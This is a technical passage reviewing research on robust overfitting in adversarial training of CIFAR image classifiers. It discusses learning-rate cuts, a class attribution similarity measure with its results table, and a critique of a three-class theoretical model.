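Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, suggest that robust overfitting begins because the smaller steps after a learning-rate cut let the network fit finer details. In their CIFAR-10 runs, overfitting began soon after any cut and never appeared if the learning rate stayed constant. To check their explanation, they collected attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60. Later versions of the network still got fewer than a quarter of these right if the learning rate stayed constant, but got most of them right after a cut.

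Suppose an attack adds faint automobile patterns to a picture of a truck. When the network finally fits this image, it learns to associate those patterns with the label "truck". An attacker can then make the network classify a new automobile as a truck by strengthening the automobile patterns already in the image, which should be easier than adding patterns from another class.

This account predicts that if attacks made the network mistake many training trucks for automobiles before the cut, they will make it mistake more test automobiles for trucks afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one. Attacked test images also contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the network mistook them for. A general account of memorisation wouldn't predict either result.

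If they are right, late adversarial training reverses the meaning of fragile features rather than suppressing them. The defender in Balcan and colleagues' game made the same kind of mistake by giving such features negative weights.

### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues think late training also discards robust features, particularly those that several classes share. Wheels, for example, distinguish an automobile from a horse but not from a truck.

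Their measure uses the last layer, where a class's logit is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight for that class. For each class, they average these products over attacked test images to list each feature's average contribution to the logit. The cosine between two classes' lists is high if the same features support both. The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive cosines over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, so it can be at most 90.

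| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best epoch | CAS, last epoch | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At each budget, CAS and robust accuracy rose together and later fell together. CAS also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. At a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, CAS hardly changed between the best and last epochs. After a catastrophic collapse in one-step training, CAS was only 2.1.

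But sharing can't determine robustness by itself. At 8/255, the final network has a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10, yet it is more robust. Something else must have improved during training and more than made up for the lost features.

Wei and colleagues support their interpretation with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and absent ones are zero. A linear classifier gives every class's own feature the weight $w_1$ and every shared feature the weight $w_2$. After the worst attack, the correct class leads a given rival by

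$$w_1(E-2\epsilon)+w_2(S-2\epsilon),$$

where $E$ is its own feature and $S$ is the feature it shares with the third class. The attacker gains 2ε on each term by lowering a feature of the correct class and raising the matching feature of the rival.

The training loss depends only on the smaller of the two leads, and therefore on the smaller of two shared features, which averages $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Training therefore gives the shared features a positive weight only if $\epsilon < \tfrac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$, but it keeps the class's own feature up to $\epsilon = \mu/2$. Wei and colleagues prove that a lower threshold for the shared features exists. They also prove that increasing $w_2$ up to $w_1$ always makes the correct class more likely to beat a given rival under attack, and conclude that training discards features that would have helped.

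That doesn't follow, because the correct class has to outscore both rivals. Take μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, just above the threshold of 0.36. A classifier that uses only each class's own feature scores the correct class above a given rival 65.5% of the time, and one that weights both kinds of feature equally does so 71.4% of the time. But the first classifier scores the correct class above both rivals whenever it scores it above one, so its robust accuracy is still 65.5%, while the second's is only 57.4%. Dropping the shared features therefore works better here. The model also averages the loss over the whole data distribution, so it has no separate training set to overfit.

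The case for shared features therefore rests on the measurements and training with soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the correct one. When Wei and colleagues took these labels from another trained network, CAS barely changed between the best and last epochs. Other researchers had found that such labels reduce robust overfitting. They might do this by preserving shared features, but they also discourage a network from fitting each training image with full confidence, which should limit memorisation.

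Memorisation explains the benefit of extra images more easily than a loss of shared features does, because a larger training set is harder to memorise. Both could happen in the same network, since one that has memorised its training images can classify them without using shared features such as wheels. Either way, the network learns whatever lowers the loss on attacked training images. Late in training, it may not only suppress fragile features but also use them with the wrong label or drop robust ones. Wei and colleagues suggest designing networks that emphasise shared features. Training such a network with ordinary labels would show whether keeping those features is enough to prevent the decline.
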